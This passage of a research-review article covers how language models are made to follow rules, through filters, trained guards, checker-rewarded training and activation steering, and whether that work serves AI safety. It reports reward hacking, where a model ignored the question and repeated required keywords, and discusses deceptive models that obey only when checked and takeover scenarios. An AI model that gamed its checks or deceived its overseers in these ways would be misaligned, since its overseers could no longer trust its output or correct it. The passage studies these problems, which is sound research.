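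The failures that contractors found in the final classifier also seemed less serious. The worst of ten failures of the first classifier described someone who had just lost their only hand. The worst of ten for the final one showed a dead character meeting her father in the afterlife, which implies that he had died too. But a single researcher rated the failures, and the researchers found much worse ones when they used the tool. After the paper came out, one of them spent about 40 minutes producing a completion that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and continued with a list of patrol boats and spying methods. The classifier scored it 0.10%, below the threshold.

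Astral Codex Ten describes several of these examples as opening with a gentle romantic scene, briefly mentioning extreme violence, and then switching to text from an unrelated genre. The classifier apparently scored each passage by its overall style, even though the text stated the injury outright.

### What the team thought had gone wrong

Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022) that it had fallen well short of a system with no known failures, and attributed this to several of its own decisions.

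The first was the contractors' instructions, which were to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. The easiest way to do that was to make the injury barely noticeable, so the training data consisted mostly of borderline cases and had few examples like the exploding eyes. Paying contractors for the most obvious injuries they could get past the classifier would have produced more useful data.

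The team also retrained the classifier too rarely, only once while collecting examples with the rewriting tool, so contractors could reuse the same few tricks. The team suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of these edited texts, which would not help against a new kind of attack. More frequent retraining would have made the old tricks useless and forced the contractors to look for others.

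The team also thought that models this small could not learn much from about 6,000 tool-assisted examples. In a quick follow-up, they set the threshold at 50% instead of 0.18%, and the classifier then accepted more than 99% of a held-out set of such examples, most of which contained injuries. It had come to give these texts slightly higher injury scores without learning to identify the injuries in them.

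Finally, the rule made it easy for a classifier to fail just by misunderstanding the text. A classifier that does not infer what happens when Jackie's timer runs out will miss the injury, even if it has learned the rule well. Ziegler said in the podcast that the definition had been too broad. He would have preferred a narrow definition for the test, such as injuries that the text describes openly, and a wider one for training, to give the classifier a margin of safety around the cases that mattered.

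Most of these explanations are untested, because the researchers did not repeat the experiment with the changes. The explanation about instructions has the best support, since the researchers used the same tool as the contractors and found much more obvious failures.

### Steering away from the event token by token

A filter checks finished outputs, so the computation spent on rejected ones is wasted. Several methods from the same period instead adjusted the probability of each token according to how the text would probably turn out. FUDGE, a 2021 method by Yang and Klein, trains a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text will have a wanted property. It multiplies each candidate token's probability by that prediction.

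Suppose a story has reached "He raised his gun and", and the generator gives "fired" a probability of 0.6 and "lowered" a probability of 0.1. The classifier estimates that the sentence has a 20% chance of ending without an injury after "fired" and a 95% chance after "lowered". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.12 for "fired" and 0.095 for "lowered", so "fired" goes from six times as likely as "lowered" to about 1.3 times as likely.

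The prediction plays the same role that Φ, the chance of a valid ending, plays in the correction for masking. If the predictions were perfect, FUDGE would produce the same distribution as discarding every story with an injury, but without wasted attempts. But predicting the end of a sentence from its first few words is harder than judging the whole sentence, and the errors affect every token.

GeDi and DExperts avoid running a classifier on each candidate. GeDi compares the probabilities that a small language model gives each token when asked for wanted text and when asked for unwanted text. DExperts uses two small models, one trained on each kind of text, and adds the difference between their logits to the generator's logits. All three methods make the event less likely but don't rule it out, so an operator may still want a filter at the end.

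### Output classifiers in 2026

Companies and research groups now publish classifiers, often called guards, that anyone can run on a model's answers. Most check for several kinds of harmful content, such as instructions for weapons or encouragement of self-harm.

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested guards from many developers, as well as general language models prompted to act as guards. An open-weight model with its safety training removed wrote 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless answers, and a second model paraphrased them. The table shows the five systems that caught the most harmful answers. The last column, which is not from the study, applies the formula above to a generator that breaks the rule 2% of the time.

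| Classifier | Weights | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers rejected | Harmful answers left, from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | open | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.09% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | open | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.2 | closed | 95.4% | 0.0% | 0.09% |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | open | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.12% |

The shares caught don't differ significantly, so the open-weight classifiers did as well as the closed one. Qwen3Guard is a better choice than Ministral because it lets through about as many harmful answers but rejects almost nothing by mistake. Ministral's score may also be slightly too high, because a related Mistral model wrote the answers. In an early run, before Waibl and colleagues began paraphrasing the texts, Ministral had an implausibly large lead.

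These answers were deliberately clear-cut, and only 300 of them were harmless. A classifier that rejected none of those 300 could still have an actual false-alarm rate of about 1%.

Filters make more errors on answers that are harder to judge. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) tested their company's open-weight guard on six public collections of labelled answers. Overall, it missed 19.5% of the unsafe answers and rejected 14.3% of the safe ones, but the rates varied widely between collections. The last column again assumes that 2% of the generator's answers are unsafe.

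| Collection | Unsafe answers missed | Safe answers rejected | Unsafe answers left, from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.14% |
| XSTest | 6.4% | 5.4% | 0.14% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 7.9% | 27.0% | 0.22% |
| BeaverTails | 19.4% | 18.3% | 0.48% |
| SafeRLHF | 21.1% | 17.7% | 0.52% |
| WildGuardTest | 30.1% | 4.9% | 0.64% |

On WildGuardTest, which includes answers to prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, the filter would remove only about two thirds of the unsafe answers. Other guards also perform poorly on these collections. Lenin and colleagues compare them by F1, which combines the share of unsafe answers caught with the share of rejections that were justified. Their own guard averages 83.6 out of 100, as does Qwen3Guard 8B, which did very well on the clear-cut answers. Llama Guard 4 averages 68.9, and ShieldGemma 9B averages 62.3. Lenin and colleagues took the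 rival guards' scores from other groups' reports.

A guard can also score well without judging the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their guard on 332 pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, to the same prompt. It rejected only the unsafe answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never rejected only the safe answer, a mistake that a guard judging the answers would sometimes make. The guard had evidently learned to judge the prompt, because nearly every unsafe answer in its training data was unsafe from the first word. Further training on 106,043 answers designed to correct such errors raised its average F1 from 72.8 to 83.6. The injury classifier may have learned a similar shortcut when it learned to recognise the style of edited texts.

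HaloGuard scores an answer while the generator is still writing it and can stop the answer partway through. The user doesn't have to wait for the whole answer, but may see some unsafe text before it stops. If even a small amount of visible unsafe text is unacceptable, Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text before displaying it.

The injury classifier missed 0.08% of injuries on ordinary prompts, a far lower rate than these newer guards achieve. But its task was much easier, because it had a single rule to enforce and the generator it later filtered had largely written its training set. Its strict threshold also rejected a quarter of harmless completions, which would be a serious problem for a general assistant, where a rejected answer often has no equally good replacement.

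None of the standard guards is meant to enforce a rule like "nobody gets hurt", since injuries in fiction are not normally considered harmful content. Some newer guards, including GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Shieldstral, accept a written policy, so an operator could give them the injury rule without training a classifier. Their scores on harmful content do not show how well they would apply that rule. To find out, the operator would have to label a sample of stories that includes extra fight scenes, where a filter is most likely to fail.

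## Building the rule into the model by training or steering

A filter leaves the model unchanged, so the model keeps writing bad outputs and the operator keeps spending compute on them. Training and steering instead make the model break the rule less often. Training adjusts the weights, and steering changes the activations while the model writes.

### Training on answers that a program has checked

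The simplest kind of training shows the model good examples. People usually write these, but the model can write its own if a program can pick out the ones that obey the rule. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a training set this way in *Verifiable Format Control for Large Language Model Generations*. They collected about 60 constraint templates, such as a rule to answer in a given language, and paired each with a Python function that checks whether a response obeys it. They then attached one to three constraints to each of thousands of everyday questions.

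The functions marked each of the model's answers as a pass or a fail. Small models often failed every attempt at a prompt. Showing the model one of its own wrong answers as an example raised the share of single-constraint prompts with at least one correct answer from 55% to 79%.

Supervised fine-tuning first raised the probability of the answers that passed. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then used pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the passing answer more likely relative to the failing one. Wang and colleagues ran both stages with one, then two, then three constraints per prompt, and collected new answers from the latest model each time.

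| Test of Llama 3 8B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint | 60.4% | 85.6% |
| Two constraints | 31.9% | 59.7% |
| Three constraints | 15.8% | 38.4% |
| IFEval, whole prompts | 68.2% | 68.5% |
| General instructions (InfoBench) | 83.1% | 78.1% |

With three constraints, the trained model slightly outperformed GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 35.3%. The two training stages worked much better together than separately. In the single-constraint round, supervised fine-tuning alone raised the score from 59.8% to 61.2%, DPO alone raised it to 63.3%, and using both raised it to 78.0%.

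The IFEval results that Wang and colleagues cite give little support to their claim that the improvement carries over to other tests. Llama 3 barely changed, Mistral 7B fell from 40.9% to 37.5%, and only the older Llama 2 7B clearly improved. Llama 3 and Mistral also became slightly worse at following general instructions. These two models seem to have learned little beyond the constraints they were trained on.

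### Using the checker as a reward

Reinforcement learning lets the model write freely, scores the result, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works only if the model sometimes follows the rule already. *VerIF* (2025) tested two open-weight models on IFEval and found that their scores rose by more than 20% when they had 64 attempts at each prompt instead of one. The models could already write many compliant answers, so training could make those answers more common.

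In ReFF, Yao and colleagues gave the model a reward of +1 if its answer passed the format checker and −1 if it failed. They also applied a penalty that grew as the trained model's probabilities moved away from the original model's. This penalty helps keep training from damaging the model's other abilities.

An all-or-nothing reward works poorly for long outputs. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score, and the model has no better attempt to learn from. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave partial credit. Their reward is the share of an output's tokens that are correct under the schema. They then compared each answer with the model's other answers to the same prompt. With *K* answers, the advantage of answer *i* is

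*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (sum of the other answers' rewards) / (*K* − 1)

Suppose the model writes four JSON objects for one schema:

| Answer | Reward | Average reward of the others | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully valid | 1.0 | 0.67 | +0.33 |
| One value of the wrong type | 0.9 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Several fields wrong | 0.6 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Valid only in the first half | 0.5 | 0.83 | −0.33 |

The update makes the tokens of the first two answers more likely and those of the last two less likely. A larger advantage shifts them more, but a cap limits how far one update can usefully shift any token's probability. The update does not locate the mistake, so the correct tokens in a bad answer also lose probability. Over many prompts this mostly evens out, because correct tokens appear more often in good answers. If the fully valid answer were missing, an all-or-nothing reward would give the other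 three the same failing score, and the model would learn nothing from them. The example leaves out a second, learned reward that Lu and colleagues added to the schema score.

They tested the method on public schemas they had kept out of the training set. The table shows the share of outputs that passed.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.5% | 56.5% | 72.5% |
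| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5% | 60.6% | 79.7% |

GPT-4o scored 61.1%. In a shorter experiment on the 3B model, an all-or-nothing reward raised the score to 31.2% and partial credit raised it to 35.6%. The score rose more, to 44.9%, when the model also wrote comments about the structure before filling in each field.

A quarter of this test requires only JSON that fits the schema. The rest also checks the values of certain fields, such as a file path in a required style or a string with escaped special characters, while other fields can hold any value the schema allows. On function calls, which have to match a user's request, reinforcement learning scored higher than supervised fine-tuning for the 8B model (70.1% against 52.7%) but lower for the 3B model (57.0% against 64.1%). Its lead at 8B came largely from prompts where no available function was relevant, because the supervised model often called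 one anyway. The supervised training data also included thousands of function calls, so this is not an even comparison of the two methods.

Yao and colleagues' caption task separates the effects of the two kinds of training more clearly. The model has to split a text into captions with a maximum line length, and a quality score measures how well it places the breaks.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Valid captions | Quality score |
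|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 47.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.2% | 63.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 40.9 |
| Both, supervised first | 75.5% | 61.6 |

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated invalid captions but made the breaks worse, because the checker measures only the format. Supervised examples taught the model where good breaks go. Using both preserved most of the quality but left a quarter of the captions invalid. A mask could enforce the line limit completely, because an automaton can count characters.

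### Training compared with a grammar

Ahn, Son and Yu (2026), in *STAGE*, compared training with masking for turning a long report into a JSON object. They built examples from real spreadsheets. A language model wrote a report around each table and proposed a JSON object and schema based on it. A program then discarded any example with a JSON value it could not find in the table. Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 18,560 of these examples by supervised fine-tuning, and used XGrammar for the mask.

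| Qwen3-4B | Fits the schema | Values correct | Whole object correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 92.1% | 69.1% | 38.4% |
| Untrained, with grammar | 95.2% | 66.9% | 34.3% |
| Trained | 98.2% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Trained, with grammar | 94.1% | 88.5% | 74.5% |

The grammar improved the structure of the untrained model's output but not its values, because blocking tokens cannot correct a number the model has misread. Training improved both and did not slow generation, whereas the grammar reduced the number of reports the untrained model processed per second by 15%.

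Adding the grammar to the trained model lowered schema validity by about four points and value accuracy by about two. An exact engine never blocks a token that leads to a valid output, and all its finished outputs are valid, so the fall in validity points to gaps in the engine or to outputs that hit the length limit. Ahn and colleagues instead explain that the grammar could only remove tokens that the trained model would have chosen correctly, which an exact engine would not do. XGrammar could not compile 53 of the 851 test schemas, which are included in the figures for the trained model but not in those for the untrained model. Scoring all four versions on the same 798 schemas would show how much of the fall remains.

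The trained model also had an advantage because its training and test examples came from the same process. On a collection of real business and government documents, training raised schema validity from 78.0% to 84.9% but lowered value accuracy from 39.1% to 34.5%. The choice of training data mattered even more. Ahn and colleagues applied the same training recipe to three other data sets, and training on each of them made Qwen3-4B worse on their test. Training on a collection of function calls caused the largest drop, reducing schema validity by 47.9 points.

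Training can also prepare a model to work under a mask. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a mask can force a model into unfamiliar word sequences. In the paper's example, the model's most likely next words are "great" and "huge", but the grammar allows neither. The most likely word left is "real", which leads to "real disaster" when the right answer is "major success".

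Tuccio and colleagues use a frozen copy of the original model to compute the reward, because the mask makes every candidate valid and a format checker would score them all the same. One score measures how probable the output is given the input. The other measures how probable the input is given the output, which favours outputs that preserve the input's information. Neither score requires labelled answers.

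Across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, the method improved on masking with greedy decoding by an average of 9.8 points. The combined reward helped in all nine cases, but training on either half alone could make results worse. When the 8B model picked out names of people, places and organisations, training on the second score alone lowered its accuracy score from 75.2 to 59.7, while the combination raised it to 78.7. Beam search with the untrained model reached 85.7 on that task, but it takes more computation per answer. The trained method also needs a new round of training for each new grammar.

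### Constraints the model never trained on

Developers cannot train a model on every rule a user might invent, so it matters whether obedience carries over to new ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to measure this. The benchmark has 300 prompts with 58 types of constraint that IFEval lacks, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. At the time, leading closed models that did well on IFEval scored below 50% on IFBench.

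Pyatkin and colleagues then trained several models by reinforcement learning, with checkers as the reward. They trained on IFEval's 25 constraint types and 29 new ones, none of them from IFBench.

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |

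The trained models obeyed some new constraints but still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts. The new constraints were also partly familiar, because Pyatkin and colleagues had designed the training constraints to teach skills that models lacked, such as copying and counting, and IFBench tests many of these skills in other forms.

Small changes to familiar constraints could also lower scores. In one experiment, training on different numbers from those in the test, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test, gave lower scores than training on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked as well as the matching range, and often better. Leaving all length rules or all keyword rules out of training hurt IFEval scores the most, while leaving out rules about capital letters made little difference. Combining up to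 five or six constraints in a training prompt helped even though the test prompts had at most three.

Reinforcement learning had a clear advantage over DPO mainly on familiar constraints. With the same prompts and starting model, it scored 89.7% on IFEval, compared with 79.7% for DPO. On IFBench the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%, a difference of about four prompts.

Some newer models, such as Grok 4.20, do much better on IFBench. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it would have been in 2025, because Pyatkin and colleagues published the constraints and their checkers, and developers may since have trained on similar ones. *RL-Struct* (2025) reports 91.2% accuracy on function calls after reinforcement learning and presents this as transfer to unseen schemas, but handling a new schema in a familiar notation requires less generalisation than following a new kind of rule. An operator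 with an unusual rule still has to test it directly.

### Passing the check while ignoring the request

A checker rewards only what it measures, so an empty answer satisfies "no commas". Reinforcement learning makes any answer that earns the reward more likely, including useless ones.

Yao and colleagues saw this happen with XDL, a programming language for chemistry procedures. The checker tested only whether the code compiled. Training on this task alone raised the pass rate from 13.3% to 52.6%, but in the example they examined, the model wrote short, simple code unrelated to the request. A version trained on four tasks together passed only 14.8% of the time, but its answer to the same request was relevant. Pass rates on this task were misleading even before training. The weak model Falcon-Instruct passed 54.5% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 5.5%.

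Pyatkin and colleagues give a more extreme example. The prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. The trained model ignored the question and wrote the keywords in bold over and over.

To discourage such answers, they added a second reward from a preference model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. An answer that earned a positive reward from the checkers gained an extra point if the preference model scored it above 7, and lost half a point otherwise. AlpacaEval 2, in the last column, measures general answer quality.

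| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checker reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checker and preference model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

Training with the second reward restored most of the lost quality but removed about three quarters of the improvement on new constraints. Part of that improvement may therefore have come from putting the constraint ahead of the request. Some constraints conflict with the request. For example, it is hard to write a good recipe without using any word twice. Pyatkin and colleagues report that many models favour the recipe, while models trained on the checker's reward tend to favour the constraint.

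A rule such as "nobody gets hurt" would make this problem worse, because the reward would have to come from a fallible classifier. Training would then favour both stories without injuries and stories with injuries that the classifier misses. Adversarial training, which Redwood Research used on its injury classifier, could reduce these misses. An operator would also need a different classifier, or people, to judge the result, since the training classifier would miss the same injuries again.

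### Whether training for reasoning weakens obedience

Developers often train models to reason at length by rewarding correct answers in subjects such as mathematics. The reward usually doesn't depend on whether the model follows format instructions, so this training could plausibly make models worse at following them.

Ahn and colleagues' results appear to show such an effect, but many of the failures were probably answers that ran out of tokens during the reasoning. A version of Qwen3-4B trained for reasoning produced no readable JSON for 70.4% of reports, compared with 0.1% for ordinary Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off. Each answer could have at most 3,100 tokens, and the JSON alone needed about 1,000 on average. On another test, whose JSON objects averaged 124 tokens, the gap in format scores was much smaller, at 80.0% against 91.4%.

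Reasoning may even help when the reward covers constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained base models with a prompt template that asks for reasoning first. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54.1% on IFBench and Qwen2.5 7B reached 53.7%, about eight to ten points above the related models that had already been instruction-tuned. But the base models also had a different starting point and apparently more room to write, so the gap may not come from reasoning alone. The trained Qwen base model was also a very poor general assistant, scoring 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2.

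These results do not settle the question. A fair test would compare the same model before and after reasoning training, with a token limit high enough for it to finish.

### Finding and adding a steering direction

Steering relies on the idea that a model represents some instructions as directions in its activations. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues found such directions for format, length and word rules in four small open-weight models (*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, 2024).

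They first wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a request for JSON. For each prompt, they recorded the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of the input. They then subtracted the activations without the instruction from those with it and averaged the differences over many pairs, which cancels most of what is specific to Messi or any other subject. Dividing the average by its length gives a direction *u* with length 1.

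During generation, they add *c* × *u* to the residual stream at that layer, at every token position. For format rules, they choose the strength *c* separately at each position:

*c* = *z* − *x* · *u*

In this formula, *x* is the current activation, *x* · *u* measures how far it already points in the direction *u*, and *z* is the average of *x* · *u* over prompts that contain the instruction. If *z* is 8 and *x* · *u* is 3, *c* is 5. If *x* · *u* is already 8, the method adds nothing. Stolfo and colleagues chose the layer by trying several on separate prompts, and left the model unsteered if none helped.

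When the prompt did not state the format rule, the models followed it about 10% of the time by accident, for instance by writing a sentence that needed no commas. Steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt stated the rule, the models complied 60% to 90% of the time without steering, and steering noticeably improved compliance in two of the four models. A written instruction is much more effective than steering alone, though steering can sometimes reinforce it.

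Steering suits length particularly well because its strength can vary continuously. One model wrote a 324-word film plot without steering, an 81-word plot at a steering strength of 20, and a 23-word plot at 40. Steering towards brevity also helped the model keep to limits of one to five sentences.

Stolfo and colleagues had to change their method for word bans. The direction for excluding a word raised that word's logits, much as naming a forbidden word in a prompt can make it more likely. They therefore found the direction for *including* the word and subtracted it, which made the word less frequent whether or not the prompt mentioned the ban. In the Taboo test, steering was still far less effective than a prompt.

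Steering directions can also transfer between related models. Steering the base version of Gemma 2 2B worked better with directions from its instruction-tuned version than with its own. Because each direction is an average over many prompts, it loses details that vary from prompt to prompt. Steering did little to help the model end with a particular sentence, probably because the direction averaged over many different closing sentences.

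Steering usually lowered answer quality about as much as adding the written instruction did, but it occasionally produced repetition or nonsense. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) calls this oversteering and attributes it partly to keeping the same settings throughout an answer. It proposes adjusting the steering strength at each step according to how plausible the resulting tokens are.

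### Why steering does poorly at strict syntax

A steering direction can make a model more likely to write JSON. When Stolfo and colleagues converted their JSON direction into logits, the tokens with the highest values included an opening bracket with a brace, and the word "json". But valid JSON also requires the right symbol in each position. In the earlier example, the next character after `{"ok` must be a quotation mark, but after `{"ok":` it must begin `true` or `false`. Making JSON-like tokens more likely in general does not account for this change, whereas a grammar engine computes a new mask at every step.

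The only direct test among these sources is in a community post, *From Golden Gate Bridge to Broken JSON* (2026). Its author asked Qwen2.5-0.5B to list personal information from a text as JSON. Without fine-tuning or steering, the model produced valid JSON 86.8% of the time. Steering reduced this to 24.4%, with quotation marks missing or in the wrong places. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised validity to 96.6%, but adding steering to a fully fine-tuned model lowered it to 36.8%. The author argues that steering can adjust broad qualities such as tone, while JSON requires the model to keep track of open quotation marks and brackets.

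This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The post covers one very small model, with steering applied to four layers at once. Some of the "bad" examples used to find the direction contained wrong information instead of broken JSON, so the direction mixed accuracy with valid formatting. A better direction or weaker steering might have done less damage. The result is at least compatible with Stolfo and colleagues' successes, which included lower-case text and short answers, because the same steering is useful almost everywhere in the answer for those rules.

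## Does this work produce knowledge that safety research can reuse?

A ban on commas matters little in itself. One reason to study such rules anyway is that the results might help people who will need future AI systems to obey much more important ones. That argument rests on five premises:

1. Open-weight models allow experiments that closed models do not.
2. Obeying an arbitrary rule that someone can check resembles obeying a safety rule.
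3. What researchers learn from today's public models also holds for stronger ones.
4. Other researchers reuse the methods and lessons.
5. The benefits outweigh the costs, including any help the work gives to people who want to misuse models.

One premise can be false while another is true. For example, even if findings from today's models do not hold for stronger ones, the work can still make today's models more reliable.

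### Experiments that need the weights

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can count how often it obeys a rule, and many benchmark studies do this with closed models. Other experiments require more access.

| What the experiment needs | Examples | Possible on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Text output | Compliance rates; comparing answers with and without a ban | Yes, for the version on offer that day |
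| Probabilities for every token | Masking with any grammar; measuring semantic pressure | Rarely, since some APIs report only a few top tokens |
| Activations | Finding the layers where a ban takes effect; steering | No |
| Retraining | Comparing rewards; testing whether a rule survives further training | Only through a provider's service, if it offers one |
| Training data and earlier versions of the weights | Finding out where a behaviour came from | No, and most open-weight models lack them too |

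Michaelov and colleagues consider closed models sufficient for showing that some system can do a task and for producing solutions that someone then verifies, such as mathematical proofs. Reliably measuring or comparing closed models is possible only in principle, because providers would have to guarantee lasting access to fixed versions. When a provider retires a model, nobody can repeat the experiments on it. This has already happened with both versions of GPT-3.5 used in the test of recognising prime numbers.

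Michaelov and colleagues also explain why text alone can be uninformative. In one of their examples, Marissa forgets to bring her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something to use instead. A model that represents the scene well should assign "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if neither is its first choice. Only the probabilities can show this. Asking the model to state them doesn't help, because it has no direct access to them.

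The same applies to rules. In the failures Rana studied at the highest semantic pressure, the ban made the forbidden word slightly less likely, but someone reading only the text would conclude that the ban had done nothing.

A closed model's developer can have its employees run all of these experiments, so open weights mainly let other people run them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release enabled independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) adds that outsiders can check developers' claims and attack a model with the same tools real attackers would use. Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models, so some of them have an interest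 in arguing for openness.

Access to a model's internals does not guarantee that anyone will understand them. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe trying to do so. Greenblatt studied how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was", and found many small heuristics with no simple description. Shlegeris worked on a way to score explanations of what a network is doing, and the team got unimpressive scores when they applied it to explanations other researchers had proposed. Rana found that successful bans take effect mainly in the last two layers of one model, but this is far from an explanation of how they work.

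A model can have open weights without public training data. If its developer trained it on prompts like those in IFEval, a high IFEval score is weak evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar rules. Michaelov and colleagues therefore recommend models with public training data where possible, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM. Work on logits, activations and retraining needs open weights, but much of what researchers know about compliance did not depend on them.

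### How closely an arbitrary rule resembles a safety rule

Redwood Research chose injuries in fiction as an analogy for something a future system must never do, such as deceive its creators. People may have a slow way to judge whether an output crosses that line, such as careful review. They would then need a classifier that makes the same judgement quickly and errs on the side of caution. They would also need a single model that has learned the rule and can follow it without the classifier. The injury project planned both steps, but its published result was a classifier.

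Redwood Research gave three main reasons to start with a toy version. The techniques might be early steps towards ones that eventually work on dangerous systems. They could also serve as baselines for more elaborate proposals. The team also wanted people to be able to enforce worst-case guarantees on the strongest models at every stage of AI development, which meant starting with the models available at the time.

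Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had proposed the project and sat on Redwood Research's board, thought the analogy surprisingly good. In his view, obvious injuries to a character and obvious catastrophes should both be easy to recognise, and a model should be able to spot the injuries without learning much more about the world. The difficulty in both cases is getting it right every time, including on rare and strange inputs.

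Ziegler and colleagues estimated that even the best version of their filter would leave about 22,000 descriptions of injury in a billion outputs. Random testing cannot confirm the higher reliability that Christiano had in mind. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion outputs would require judging about three billion outputs and finding no failures. A deliberate search can find failures much sooner, though it cannot prove that none remain. Christiano wanted AI companies to have large teams that were already good at such searches by the time models became dangerous.

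Christiano acknowledged a gap in the analogy. The injury model failed by mistake, whereas a deceptive system would understand the rule, obey it whenever a check seemed likely, and break it when it could get away with it. He guessed that this made the project about half as useful, rather than a hundredth as useful.

Redwood Research gave the gap more weight in its 2022 assessment. A larger classifier might misread fewer stories, but researchers would learn little about alignment from that improvement. The catastrophes that most worried the team require skilled actions, such as hacking into a data centre and feeding its operators false data. A capable system can avoid these catastrophes by not taking those actions. The team therefore recommended tasks in which a model can fail only if it is competent.

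By that standard, a ban on commas is a poor substitute for a safety rule, because even a weak model can break it by accident. A ban on naming Paris is a closer substitute, because a model that doesn't know the capital of France will seldom say "Paris" when asked for it. In Rana's experiments, bans failed more often when the forbidden word was the model's confident answer, but nothing in them suggests that the model was trying to get around the ban.

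Another objection is that a checker misses any harm that nobody thought to measure. Simple rules can at least reproduce this problem on a small scale. Pyatkin and colleagues' model, for example, filled an answer with its required keywords, and the researchers could see the failure because such an answer is obviously useless. Simple rules are therefore convenient for studying how training exploits a gap in a checker, but they do not show how to find the gap when people cannot judge the answer themselves.

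A checkable rule is therefore a reasonable model of two safety problems, rare failures and gamed measurements, but a poor model of deception, where the main question is how a system behaves when it doesn't expect to be checked.

### Cotra's case for practising on existing models

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued more broadly in 2021 for practising on existing models. GPT-3 apparently contained a lot of information about illness, but it tended to answer health questions as a random internet user would. Cotra wanted researchers to find out how to get the best advice such a model could give, and how to tell that they had succeeded when the model contained knowledge its trainers lacked.

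Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching. It uses a model that is better at a task than one group of people, such as patients, but worse than another, such as doctors. Researchers look for tools and procedures that let the less expert group train the model to the experts' standard. The experts take no part in the training and only check the result.

Such work could build practical skill and infrastructure and expose serious problems while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. It might also help researchers discover or confirm a lasting solution. Cotra said she was very unsure how much it would help against a system that behaves well in training and later turns against people. But smaller versions of that behaviour would probably appear first, and researchers with practice would be better able to study them.

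This argument gives only weak support to research on strict formats. Cotra wanted tasks with no simple, automatic measure of success, and valued a project less the more obvious its training signal was. A JSON parser provides about as obvious a signal as possible. Cotra also thought that stopping models from doing particular bad things was valuable, but somewhat less promising than getting them to surpass their trainers' abilities.

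Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft. Yudkowsky was more favourable than Cotra had expected, but he thought the central problem was that the models were opaque. GPT-3 contained medical knowledge, and nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it. He preferred work that examined the inside of the model to work that only applied pressure from outside. He thought researchers would not have to confront anything interesting in a new mechanical task with a clear score and no people involved, because they already knew how to retrain networks.

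That criticism applies to rewarding a model for valid JSON, but less to Rana's work on forbidden words, which used a mechanical rule to look for where an instruction takes effect or fails. Hubinger also favoured research on the internals of language models.

Hubinger's main worry was that building useful products takes a lot of engineering unrelated to alignment, whereas working directly on getting GPT-3 to answer honestly would let researchers try many techniques quickly. Cotra replied that a focus on honesty might lead people to correct errors anyone could notice, while the hard cases were those where the model knew more than they did. Hubinger thought this was a good point and became more positive, but still expected a lot of wasted product engineering. Much of the work on grammar engines is engineering of this kind, such as cutting the time to compute a mask from milliseconds to microseconds.

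John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, liked the proposal but expected it to fail if carried out by training on human feedback, because that rewards what looks good to people, which may not be what is good. He compared the problem to that of a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but not the law, working with a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants. People have faced such problems for centuries without finding a good general solution. Cotra agreed that the problem was serious but thought the most impressive projects would have to go beyond simple human feedback.

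Someone who bans commas can see whether the model obeyed, so this work avoids Wentworth's problem, which researchers may have to solve for a safety rule.

### Whether findings hold for stronger models

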